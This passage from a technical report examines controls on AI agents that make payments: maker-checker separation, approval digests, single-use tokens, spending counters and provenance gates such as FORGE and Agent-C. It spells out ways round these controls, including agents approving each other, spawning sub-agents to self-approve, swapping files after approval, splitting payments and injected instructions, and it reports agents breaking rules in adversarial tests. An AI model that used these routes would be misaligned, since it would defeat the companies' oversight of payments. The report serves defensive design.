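Summaries cause a milder version of the same problem. An agent that asks for approval usually explains what it is doing and why, and the explanation repeats any misunderstanding that led to the request. COSO makes a useful distinction for financial reporting. When an AI system matches journal entries to their supporting documents, the company is relying on the system if a manager approves the posting using only the system's output, but not if the manager redoes all or a sample of the matches.

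A checker that sees only a payment, without the maker's account of it, cannot tell whether anyone asked for it. Song found that hiding the original request slightly raised the scores of the two weaker outside reviewers and made almost no difference to the strongest, but did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

Jin and colleagues got better results by changing the question than by having the model look at the image again. A model first worked out which visible detail would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. It then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. In a first test, the check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted but overturned 12.1% of the right ones, so it is still a weak filter.

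The same approach suits accounts payable better than medical images, because the deciding facts are often numbers in someone else's system. A company can have a second agent look up how many cartons the warehouse counted for an order, without showing it the invoice, rather than ask it whether the invoice looks right. A program then compares the count with the invoice. If the agent misreads the warehouse's record, the mistake will hide a billing error only if the wrong count happens to match the invoice.

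### Who controls both agents

An administrator who writes the instructions for both agents can undermine the check by mistake, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both sets of instructions. Suppose the administrator wrongly believes that the company always pays freight charges and writes this into a policy document that both agents consult. The maker adds a $30 freight charge that was never agreed with the supplier, and the checker finds it consistent with the policy, though neither agent has malfunctioned. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output, which protects better against a dishonest administrator than a mistaken one.

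The separation fails if the maker can read the checker's access token, because the maker can then issue the approval itself while the log still records two parties. Both agents may also depend on one vendor, so a single model update can change how both behave. For any pair of agents, it is worth listing everyone and everything that could alter both the proposal and the approval with one change.

Jing quotes an industry analysis which argues that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, and that agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose a gate requires only that the approver differ from the requester. Agent A can get a payment through by asking Agent B to submit the request and then approving it. A can also submit the request itself and start a new agent to approve it, with instructions that A has written. This can happen without any agent intending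 harm, because an agent trying to finish a blocked task may find either route.

The rule that counts a sub-agent's actions as its parent's closes the second route. To close the first, the gate must record more than the last sender. For each request, it would list every agent that started, instructed or supplied material to the agent that submitted it. An approver would be valid only if it is not on that list and no agent on the list started or instructed it. The gate should also choose the approver, because otherwise A and B could repeatedly approve each other's payments without either appearing on the other's list. Assigning approvers at random from a larger pool makes repeated pairing less likely, as the daily rotation of Green and Yellow officers did for bank payments.

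The objection holds for systems in which agents arrange their own approvals, but a fixed checker that the gate chooses and starts is still useful. It costs little to run and catches mistakes, which supports the guidance. Counting it as the second party that a separation rule requires is much harder to justify. For a payment that the company cannot recall, the company would need a measured rate at which the checker misses the maker's errors, evidence from outside the maker's control, and separate administrators for the two agents. Few companies are likely to have all three today.

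### Independence as a condition of the rule

Some designs make independence part of the rule itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, by Yedidel Louck, does this for facts an agent has stored. A trusted monitor records the channel each item came through. An item from a web page or an outside email cannot justify a consequential action, and neither can a note the agent later writes based on it.

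Suppose an agent has stored a supplier's new bank account number from an emailed letter. It may pay into that account only if two independent trusted principals, such as an internal registry and the bank, confirm the number, or if the user authorizes that particular payment. Further emails with the same number don't count as confirmation, and no item can be used to confirm its own contents.

Louck exhaustively checked a small formal model of the design and found no violations in its 3,270 reachable states. In tests with eight frontier models, no attack succeeded against the design, whereas up to 68% of attacks that disguised where an item came from got past existing defenses. Both results assume that the monitor labels channels correctly. Someone must also decide which principals are independent, because a formal check can't establish that. Requiring two principals limits the damage from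 one bad source only when they got their information separately. If a clerk has already copied the number from the letter into the registry, the registry's confirmation adds no independent evidence.

Another approach is to give the maker and the checker different forms of the task. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a method in which a model turns a description of a program into an exact logical specification in two formal languages, and a solver tests whether the two versions mean the same thing. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 5.72% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 10.07% when both were in one language. On another benchmark, the figure fell only from 25.23% to 21.88%. The improvement was partial, but it did not require a second vendor. Similarly, one agent could read an invoice total from the supplier's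 PDF while another calculates it from the order and the delivery record.

The checker also doesn't have to be a language model. A gate with fixed rules, like the one in Jing's system, gives the same result for an action no matter which model proposed it, and it is unlikely to repeat a model's misreading of an ambiguous sentence.

### Human approvers

A person may be the most independent checker available for a single unusual payment, but becomes less so as requests pile up. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve without looking closely after many routine requests. The Coupa agent described earlier prepared about 171 payments per batch, so at 30 seconds per payment, a proper review of one batch takes nearly an hour and a half. If one payment in 200 is wrong, an approver who approves every payment without looking is still right 99.5% of the time.

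Adding a checking agent ahead of the human approver can make this worse. Suppose a maker errs on 50 of 10,000 invoices, and a checker catches 45 of those errors but also flags 5% of the correct invoices (these figures are again illustrative). The approver then receives 45 real errors and nearly 500 false alarms, or about 11 false alarms for each error. As the maker improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the queue, and the approver has more reason to assume that the next alarm is false.

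The person may also depend on the agent in the same ways a second agent would. The agent chooses what to show and writes the explanation, and Jing notes that people are persuadable. One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and make each one harder to give without thinking. For example, the approver could enter the expected amount from the order before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits a few large payments better than a batch of 171.

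Adding people does not guarantee independence either, as Citibank found in August 2020. The bank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million, enough to pay off the outstanding loan.

One person entered the payment, a second checked the entry and a third approved it. According to the trial court's findings, the bank's software would send out the principal unless the person entering the payment redirected it to an internal account in three separate fields. That person filled in only one, and the other two passed the entry because they also believed that one field was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave anyway.

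Some lenders refused to return $504 million (Bloomberg, *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case*, 2022), and in February 2021 the trial court let them keep it. The Second Circuit vacated that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), as Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) explains. The appeal decided who could keep the money, two years after the approval process had failed to protect it.

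If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors should get past both. At Citibank, the three people held the same belief about how the software worked, so the second and third reviews added almost no protection against this mistake. A program that compared the total about to leave the bank with the interest due that day would have caught it.

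## Tying an approval to the exact action executed

At Citibank, three people approved an entry on a screen, and the bank's software then made a payment that none of them expected. An agent's action can also differ from what was approved, because time passes between the approval and the action. Suppose a manager approves a payment of $4,800 to the glove supplier. If someone changes the account number before the money leaves, the bank will make a payment that the manager never approved. If the approval stays valid after the payment, the agent can use it to pay again. Even a careful, independent approver can't prevent either failure, so the software between the approver and the bank must prevent both.

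### From proposal to log

A system that guards against both failures takes each action through five stages:

1. *Proposal.* The agent submits a typed request, which names an operation such as "pay invoice" and puts each argument in its own field. With free command text, the gate would have to work out what the command does, and there are many ways to write the same command.
2. *Verdict.* The gate allows the request, blocks it or escalates it to a person.
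3. *Credential.* After a yes, the gate issues a record that the action may run. The record contains a *digest*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the exact bytes of the action. Changing a single byte changes the digest.
4. *Execution.* A separate executor recomputes the digest just before acting, refuses if it differs, and marks the credential as used.
5. *Log.* The executor records what it did, so that an auditor can match each approval to one execution.

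The system should *fail closed*, refusing the action if anything is missing at any stage, such as the policy file or the approver's answer.

The executor repeats the gate's check because the action can change after the gate checks it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a web page that shows a payment to Alice while the user decides, then rewrites a hidden field on submission so the money goes to someone else. The proposed defense records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request the browser sends.

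### What the digest has to cover

A digest protects only the bytes that go into it. The pay-invoice tool described earlier takes an invoice number and looks up the supplier's bank account in the register. A digest of the request alone would still match after somebody edited the register.

Software deployment has the same problem. A reviewer typically approves one file, which then calls on others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 20 public code repositories and found 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a file the approved run would read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a digest of that file would have missed the change. These were ordinary edits by developers. One repository supplied 130 of the 296, and without it the share is 43.6%. If the digest covered every file the run reads, a standing approval would lapse on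 about one commit in ten.

Having the agent list those files is risky. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, they computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 runs and covered every necessary file in 59. But in two runs, an agent approving a cloud deployment computed a correct digest of the wrong files, including none of the 42 that defined the deployment. The gate should therefore compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

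When the gate issues the credential also matters. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment request that names the payee by an alias, which another program translates into an account number. If an attacker controls that program and the gate issues the credential after the translation, the credential will match the attacker's payment. A digital signature doesn't help, because it shows only which program produced the number. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, require separate evidence from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account.

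An approval can also go out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent executed. In the other 5, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change confirm, in the same indivisible step, that one complete and current justification covers it.

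A gate needs to check that a single approval meets every condition, because different approvals can satisfy separate checks. Suppose a manager approves an invoice for $4,800 and the supplier then corrects it to $5,200. The manager approves the new version, then withdraws that approval, but nobody cancels the first one. If the gate checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current invoice, the first approval passes one check and the withdrawn approval passes the other. The gate would then pay $5,200 that nobody currently approves.

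In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents running models from OpenAI and Anthropic fixed bugs and tried to publish the code after its owner had withdrawn permission. A check that compared only versions let through all twelve attempts, and the full check let through none.

### Using an approval once

The usual way to prevent reuse of an approval is a single-use token. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* how a payment can still go out twice. A user confirms a $500 transfer and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent then receives a new token for the same confirmation and sends another $500, even though it has used each token only once.

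This can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues tested three model families in 10,152 runs where the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain, and the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost and 24% after a delegation or restart.

The researchers propose keeping a lasting record of the user's confirmation, which states the action and how many times it may happen. The system marks the record as "prepared" before calling the tool and as "committed" once it has a receipt. If a crash leaves the record at "prepared", the system retries with the same reference number, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The reference number comes from the record, so a restored agent can't create a new one. This works only if the bank recognizes repeated numbers and the system recognizes the same action when the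 agent words it differently. In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent requests, the system wrongly accepted 13.9% as new actions. Adding rules for each tool cut the figure to 0.9%.

In *Agenra*'s simpler approach, an approval expires even if the tool fails. A proof shows that each approval leads to at most one call. The drawback is that if the tool's reply is lost, the manager has to decide whether to approve the payment again without knowing whether the first one went through.

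### Jing's test of the full chain

Jing, an independent researcher, built the whole chain for agents that run commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts actions, and a gate with 17 fixed rules judges them. An executor rechecks each credential before running anything, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing assumes the agent itself is the attacker but cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log.

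The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse its approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing fixed the cases in advance and ran them on eight variants of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised attacks that a variant permits, excluding five that could never have run. If the gate escalates an action to a person, Jing counts it as permitted, pessimistically assuming that the agent approves its own request.

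These are the five variants that are easiest to compare:

| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted, of 117 | Ordinary tasks denied, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full chain, without the executor's byte check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full chain with the byte check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

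In the 31 cases aimed at approvals, the byte check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It makes no difference against disguised attacks because they don't change anything after approval.

The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes from the sandbox, which limits where programs can write regardless of how the command is worded. A sandbox is an ordinary security measure unrelated to approvals, and Jing warns against crediting its effect to the separation of duties.

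The 7.7% is also partly an estimate, because Jing scored the full benchmark with a model of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The model had predicted success for five entirely different attacks, so the two rates agree less than they seem to. The real sandbox still matters, since in 88 paired runs, turning it off let through 45 attacks that it had stopped.

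The headline rate leaves out the 74 openly dangerous operations. The deployed system's false-allow rate on those was 23.0%, which would be 17 operations. The gate may have escalated some of the 17 to a person, which would make the result less alarming.

Of the 54 ordinary tasks, 11 (20.4%) were denied. Five of those were read-only operations that the sandbox model had misclassified as writes, and excluding them gives the 11.1% in the table. The gate had approved the other six, but the sandbox refused them, mostly because the two had different lists of permitted folders. Matching the lists should prevent many of these refusals.

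Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to seek approval before any dangerous action. Three models judged 150 cases five times each under that instruction. By majority answer, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. None delayed more than 1 of 30 ordinary tasks. The models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

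This comparison is weaker than it looks because the scoring counts asking for approval as permitting the action. The models had instructions to ask, so one that obeyed perfectly could score as badly as one that ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of its answers across all the cases. The models were also tested on 59 disguised attacks, and the gate on 117. The result is better evidence that asking for approval achieves little when the agent can approve its own request.

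Jing worked alone on one machine and wrote both the system and the attacks against it. The study did not test whether colluding agents could get around the gate by approving each other's requests. Most of the cases consist of a single action, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how the system would handle a harmful combination of actions.

### Four defects and the missing log records

Jing found four defects in the system, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. An early version checked the digest of the request but not of the file it would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In two of seven trials, the swapped file deleted a decoy. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to replay a used approval. After Jing fixed both defects, no swapped file ran and no replay succeeded.

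The third defect was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. Because the system failed closed, these failures looked like strict enforcement. Failing closed is still the right default, but it can hide a broken feature, so tests need to include requests that should succeed.

The fourth defect was that the log lost records when multiple processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two processes and 31.32% with eight. When the tests ran one after another, every action left a complete record. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses in every test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

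Lost records also weaken the other controls. Jing's executor checks the log for whether an approval has already been used, so a missing record could make the approval usable again. Similarly, if the log has lost the entry showing that an agent registered a supplier, the gate may let that agent approve the supplier's invoices despite a separation rule. To fail closed, the gate has to detect that a record is missing. Jing's system originally skipped damaged lines without warning and needed a separate check to count them.

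### Writing and running programs in L3M

Operating systems have long prevented memory from being writable and executable at the same time, so that an attacker who writes data cannot run it as code. Eisenach and colleagues apply this rule to authority in L3M, where no party both writes a program and runs it. A writer edits the program, a gate approves its exact bytes by digest, and an executor runs only those bytes and can write only to a fresh output folder.

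For a build script, which only a person can approve, the digest covers the script, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. Any later edit to any of these cancels the approval. This deals with much of the problem Hossen measured.

Two agents can also divide the work. A builder writes and compiles the program but has no authority to run it. A runner receives the finished program by digest and cannot change it. If a planted instruction takes over the builder, the harmful program doesn't run unless someone passes it to the runner. If one takes over the runner, the runner can still write only to the output folder. Compiling can also run code, so the build needs its own sandbox. The small tools that L3M's agents write for themselves are an exception to the rule, as described earlier.

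L3M can similarly separate access to private data from access to the network. One agent reads the private data and has no network access, while another searches the web and can't read the data. If the first may send only k bytes to the second, the second can reveal at most 8k bits of the private data. For a 200-byte question, that is 1,600 bits, however many web pages the second agent visits. The bound requires a fixed message length and no other channel between the agents, including message timing. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

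Eisenach and colleagues have computer-checked proofs of many individual checks, but no proof that the checks together make a whole session safe. They also tested having a second model review every shell command, with a person deciding only when the two models still disagreed. On 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, review didn't significantly change the success rate of about 42%, but it increased model calls by roughly 85%. Claude Code with its permission checks turned off solved 59.5% of the tasks. Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of that gap to their harness, which they have not yet tuned.

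### Tracing each field to a trusted source

A digest shows that the executed action is the approved one, but not where its contents came from. If an agent copies an account number from a forged invoice into a payment, the digest will still match at every stage. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore adds three checks at the gate. The gate checks whether each important field comes from a source allowed to set it, whether trusted code has authorized the exact effect, and whether the call itself is allowed, including its timing and the number of times it runs. The results go into a manifest for that action, and the gate issues a single-use permission for the manifest.

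Under this scheme, an outside invoice could supply the invoice number once trusted code had checked that the number was genuine. That check would cover only the number, so the invoice could not also supply the bank account or declare the payment approved. The agent could still quote the invoice in a comment. Typed requests alone don't provide this protection. In all 192 of Santos-Grueiro's core test cases, checking only the request's format let an unauthorized value through.

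In 400 coding tasks, the full system let through no unauthorized field, effect or call. This is mostly evidence that the gate works as designed, since it was built to block those things. The agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. In 73 the gate could not parse the model's output, in 61 the effect had no authorization, and in 35 an authorized action ran but didn't accomplish the task. Writing the policies also takes considerable work. The 24 types of action in the study had 149 fields to classify, and a first review found 18 problems, including policies that accepted ordinary text as proof of approval.

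Even when a payment is fully traced, the approver is still judging that payment alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that shows the approver what the pending action would complete when combined with the earlier steps. In the fictitious supplier example, a manager would learn that the agent asking to pay $4,900 had also registered the supplier and recorded the delivery. A full log contains the same facts, but the manager would have to piece them together for every payment.

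## Checking each action against the history before it

A gate can derive those facts itself if it keeps a record of earlier events and checks it before each action. It doesn't always need the whole log. Storing one word per purchase is enough to enforce an order of steps, and one number per recipient is enough to enforce a spending limit. Rules about where information came from require more data, because the gate has to determine which earlier events could have influenced the action.

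### An automaton for the order of steps

A *finite automaton* consists of a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. To ensure that payment comes only after an order, a delivery and an approval, a gate can keep one automaton for each purchase:

| Current state | Place order | Record delivery | Approve invoice | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Ordered | | | |
| Ordered | | Delivered | | |
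| Delivered | | | Approved | |
| Approved | | | | Paid |
| Paid | | | | |

An empty cell means the gate blocks the action and leaves the state unchanged. Actions with no column, such as reading an email, go through without changing the state.

Suppose an agent buys gloves on order 812. It places the order (Ordered), and the warehouse records the delivery (Delivered). The agent reads an email from the supplier, which doesn't change the order's state. A manager approves the invoice (Approved), and the agent pays (Paid). If the agent tries to pay again, the gate blocks the call because the last row is empty.

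An hour after order 813 is placed, the supplier emails to say that the gloves are on their way and payment is due. The agent asks the manager to approve the invoice, but the gate blocks the request because the order is still in the Ordered state. The agent then tries to pay, and the gate blocks that too. Once the gloves arrive, the purchase can continue as usual.

Real purchases are often more complicated. A supplier may want a deposit before it delivers, and 40 cartons may arrive in two lots. The company can add states for these cases or accept the false denials.

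The fictitious-supplier scheme, as first described, never places an order, so this gate would block it at the first delivery record. But an agent that is also allowed to place orders can add a false one for each delivery. The scheme then takes 49 calls instead of 37, all in the correct sequence. The automaton doesn't stop it because its states don't record who took each step.

The state should change only when an action has succeeded. If it changed as soon as the agent requested approval, a request that the manager refused would still allow the payment. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, avoids this problem by permitting a sale of shares only if approval for the same stock and number of shares was granted within the past hour.

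### Checking a call while the model writes it

With Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, a company writes separate rules instead of one table. In its notation, the rule that approval must come before payment would be:

```
Before(pay(order = x), True, approve(order = y), x == y)
```

Any payment for order x needs an earlier approval call for the same order. The company can replace `True` with a condition that narrows the rule, for instance to payments above $1,000. The last part can also test what the earlier call returned, so that a refused approval doesn't count. Two more rules require delivery before approval and the order before delivery. Unlike the automaton, these three rules would still let the agent pay twice on one approval, so the company has to forbid a second payment separately.

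To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the history and translates the history and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a continuation of the run that would satisfy every rule. If the call would make a payment before its required approval, no continuation can satisfy the rules, so Agent-C rejects the call. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. Agent-C reports an error if the agent finishes without closing the file.

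Most gates wait until a call is finished before refusing it, but with an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene during generation. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks each argument's type as it appears. The solver then checks the complete call before it runs. If the call fails this check, Agent-C deletes it and has the model choose again from the same point. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. In a comparison using Qwen3-8B, rewinding instead of resending raised the share of retail tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut output from about 600 tokens to 359 per run.

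Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with 17 adversarial tasks added to each. With Agent-C, no agent broke a rule in any test. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the rules in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks and 70.0% of airline tasks. It broke a rule in 13 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks and achieved the harmful goal in 5. In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its instructions forbade.

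Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with the policies that Agent-C enforces, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The task completion rate is more informative. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline, and GPT-5 also improved in both. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task as complete only if the agent followed the policy. Still, the rules didn't lower either model's completion rate, though they did slow the work. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

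### A running total for each recipient

Rules about order don't limit how often a correct sequence may repeat. For that, a gate can keep the total T(r, d) paid to recipient r on day d. With a limit of L, it allows a payment of x only if

T(r, d) + x ≤ L

and then adds x to the total. Suppose L is $10,000 and the agent makes all twelve payments to the fictitious supplier on one day:

| Payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
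|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $4,900 | Allow |
| 2 | $4,900 | $9,800 | Allow |
| 3 | $9,800 | $14,700 | Block |
| 4 to 12 | $9,800 | $14,700 | Block |

If the agent attempts all twelve $4,900 payments in one day, a daily limit reduces the company's loss from $58,800 to $9,800. But at two payments a day, all twelve go through in six days, and at one a week, the daily total never exceeds $4,900. Resetting the total at midnight also lets the agent make two payments at 11:50 p.m. and two more at 12:10 a.m., moving $19,600 in twenty minutes. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours would stop the third of these payments.

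The definition of a recipient also matters. If the gate keeps a total for each supplier number, the agent can register a second supplier with the same bank account and start again from zero. Keeping a total for each bank account prevents this.

Simultaneous payments can get past a spending limit that counts only completed transfers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) covers the policy language Amazon's customers use to write such limits. In Amazon's example, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero at each check, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. If the twelve payments to the fictitious supplier were simultaneous, the first kind of rule would allow them all and the second would allow only two.

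So the gate should count an approval only after somebody has given it, but count a payment as soon as the agent requests it. However, a payment the bank rejects will then still use up part of the limit unless the gate subtracts it afterward.

The counter also has to outlast the agent's session. In Amazon's product, the history covers a single session, the caller supplies the session's ID, and no window can exceed 24 hours. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. Changing one of these policies also resets the count, because it ends the open sessions. The policies are useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but a company would need to keep a total per bank account somewhere else.

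### A graph of what influenced what

Neither the automaton nor the counter tracks where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a gate that tracks this. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, a message that a model writes gets an arrow from everything in the model's context at the time.

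FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. In the rules below, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". They block an email to an outsider when untrusted text has influenced it and it may contain a secret:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
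Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to send an email.

1. The document came from outside, so the first line marks it as tainted.
2. The email depends on the document, so the second line marks the email as tainted too.
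3. In the same way, the third and fourth lines mark the confidential file and then the email as secret.
4. The email is going to an outsider and has both marks, so the last line denies it.

The second and fourth lines are recursive, so the marks follow a chain of influence of any length, through summaries, notes and messages to other agents. Datalog always produces a single answer from a finite set of facts, usually quickly. FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond even with 32 agents running at once.

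The rule targets prompt injection, so it applies only when both marks are present. If the agent reads only the confidential file and emails it to an outsider, whether by mistake or in pursuit of its own goal, the email is not tainted and goes through. To block such emails too, a company has to drop the taint condition, but that will also block more legitimate email.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without keeping the graph, by storing a label on each file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential server inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Copying the inventory also copies its label, so Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. Tether first runs each command in a disposable sandbox and uses the operating system's records to infer which files the command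 read and wrote, so it can handle scripts, whose effects are hard to predict from their text.

On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack its method could represent and wrongly denied actions in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures exclude attacks that broke no data-flow rule and runs that relied on things Tether cannot trace, such as database queries.

### Approvals and separation of duties as rules

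Datalog can also require that something has happened. For invoices, an approval rule might be:

```
HasApproval(a) :- PaysInvoice(a, i), DependsOn(a, e), Approves(e, i).
Deny(a)        :- Payment(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Both conditions in the first line must refer to the same invoice i, or an approval for one invoice would count for another. FORGE's airline policy allows a similar error. It requires the customer to confirm a change, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation that led to the action, even one about a different reservation. Its retail policy ties the confirmation to a particular order.

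Missing records affect the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. If the graph has lost an approval, the gate blocks a legitimate payment. If the graph has lost the arrow from the confidential file, the gate lets the secret leave. Extra arrows have the reverse effects. Palumbo and colleagues call them conservative, which is right for the rule about secrets, but under an approval rule an extra arrow could let an approval count toward an unrelated payment.

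A separation-of-duties rule for the fictitious supplier fits the same notation:

```
SameParty(p, p) :- Agent(p).
SameParty(p, q) :- StartedBy(p, r), SameParty(r, q).
SameParty(p, q) :- StartedBy(q, r), SameParty(p, r).
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, s), By(a, p), RegisteredBy(s, q), SameParty(p, q).
```

The last line denies a payment to supplier s if the paying agent and the agent that registered the supplier count as one party. The first three lines define "one party" to include an agent and its sub-agents at every level. If Agent 12 registers supplier 4471 and then tries to pay it, the gate blocks the first payment. If Agent 12 starts Agent 40 to make the payment, the second line links the two agents and the gate blocks that payment too.

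If one scheduler starts every agent in the company, they all count as the same party under this definition, and the gate blocks every payment to a supplier that any of them registered. To avoid this, the company would have to leave the scheduler out of the `StartedBy` facts. The `RegisteredBy` fact should come from the supplier register, because FORGE builds its graph one session at a time.

### Why a log in time order is not enough

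Suppose a payroll agent and a purchasing agent work at the same time and share a notebook. The log of their actions reads:

1. The purchasing agent reads a supplier's quote.
2. The payroll agent reads the salary file and writes a note.
3. The purchasing agent emails the supplier.

The email may contain salaries if the purchasing agent had the note in its context when it wrote the email, and is harmless otherwise. The log is the same in both cases, so a gate that relies on it can't distinguish them. FORGE's graph has an arrow from the note to the email only if the note was in the agent's context.

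Approvals pose the same problem. When several agents run at once, a log may show a manager's approval before a payment even though the manager gave that approval to a different agent. FORGE can require the approval to be one of the events that led to the payment.

The graph is useful because it records the inputs to each message and makes them easy to search. A log that also recorded the full context behind every message would contain the same information. The benefit arises mostly when there are several agents. When one agent works in a single conversation, each message depends on everything before it, so the graph adds little to the log. A gate then has to examine the contents of the call to distinguish a safe email from an unsafe one.

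### AgentDojo and information-flow designs

AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests used on Kairos, covers this single-agent case. Its tasks involve simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the agent sends the money to a supplier that appears in the past transactions, while in the other it sends the money to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email.

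*Information-flow control* restricts what an agent may do according to where its information came from. Palumbo and colleagues cite CaMeL (2025) as a design that separates the plan from the data. CaMeL derives the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step, though it could still supply a false value, such as an account number, for a step already in the plan. But some tasks can't be planned in advance, because the right next step depends on what a document says.

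FIDES, another 2025 design, labels information instead. Its rules forbid consequential actions once untrusted text is in the agent's context, and forbid sending confidential information to anyone not cleared for it. Palumbo and colleagues wrote these rules in Datalog and compared them with their own *provenance policy*, which checks each argument of an action separately. Under this policy, the agent may email an address the user typed, even if it has read untrusted text since, but not an address that appeared only in that text. The user must also have asked for that kind of action.

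Some requests describe a target without naming it, such as "delete the largest file". FORGE works out the largest file from the folder listing and compares it with the agent's choice. At first, an agent could delete the right file, list the folder again, and then delete the next largest. A second rule now blocks a deletion if a different file matched the request in any earlier listing.

The tests used GPT-4o, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in each of five rounds. In every configuration below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

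| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. FORGE had blocked most of the attacks that the benchmark still counted as successful. Excluding those, about 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded. In all of these, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call for a gate to block.

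Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's rules on an ordinary agent without the planner in the full FIDES design, so the comparison is fair between the two sets of rules but not between FORGE and FIDES. That planner hides tool results until the model needs them, which should keep untrusted text out of the context for longer. The low score is still a useful warning for an accounts-payable agent without such a planner, since every invoice is untrusted text.

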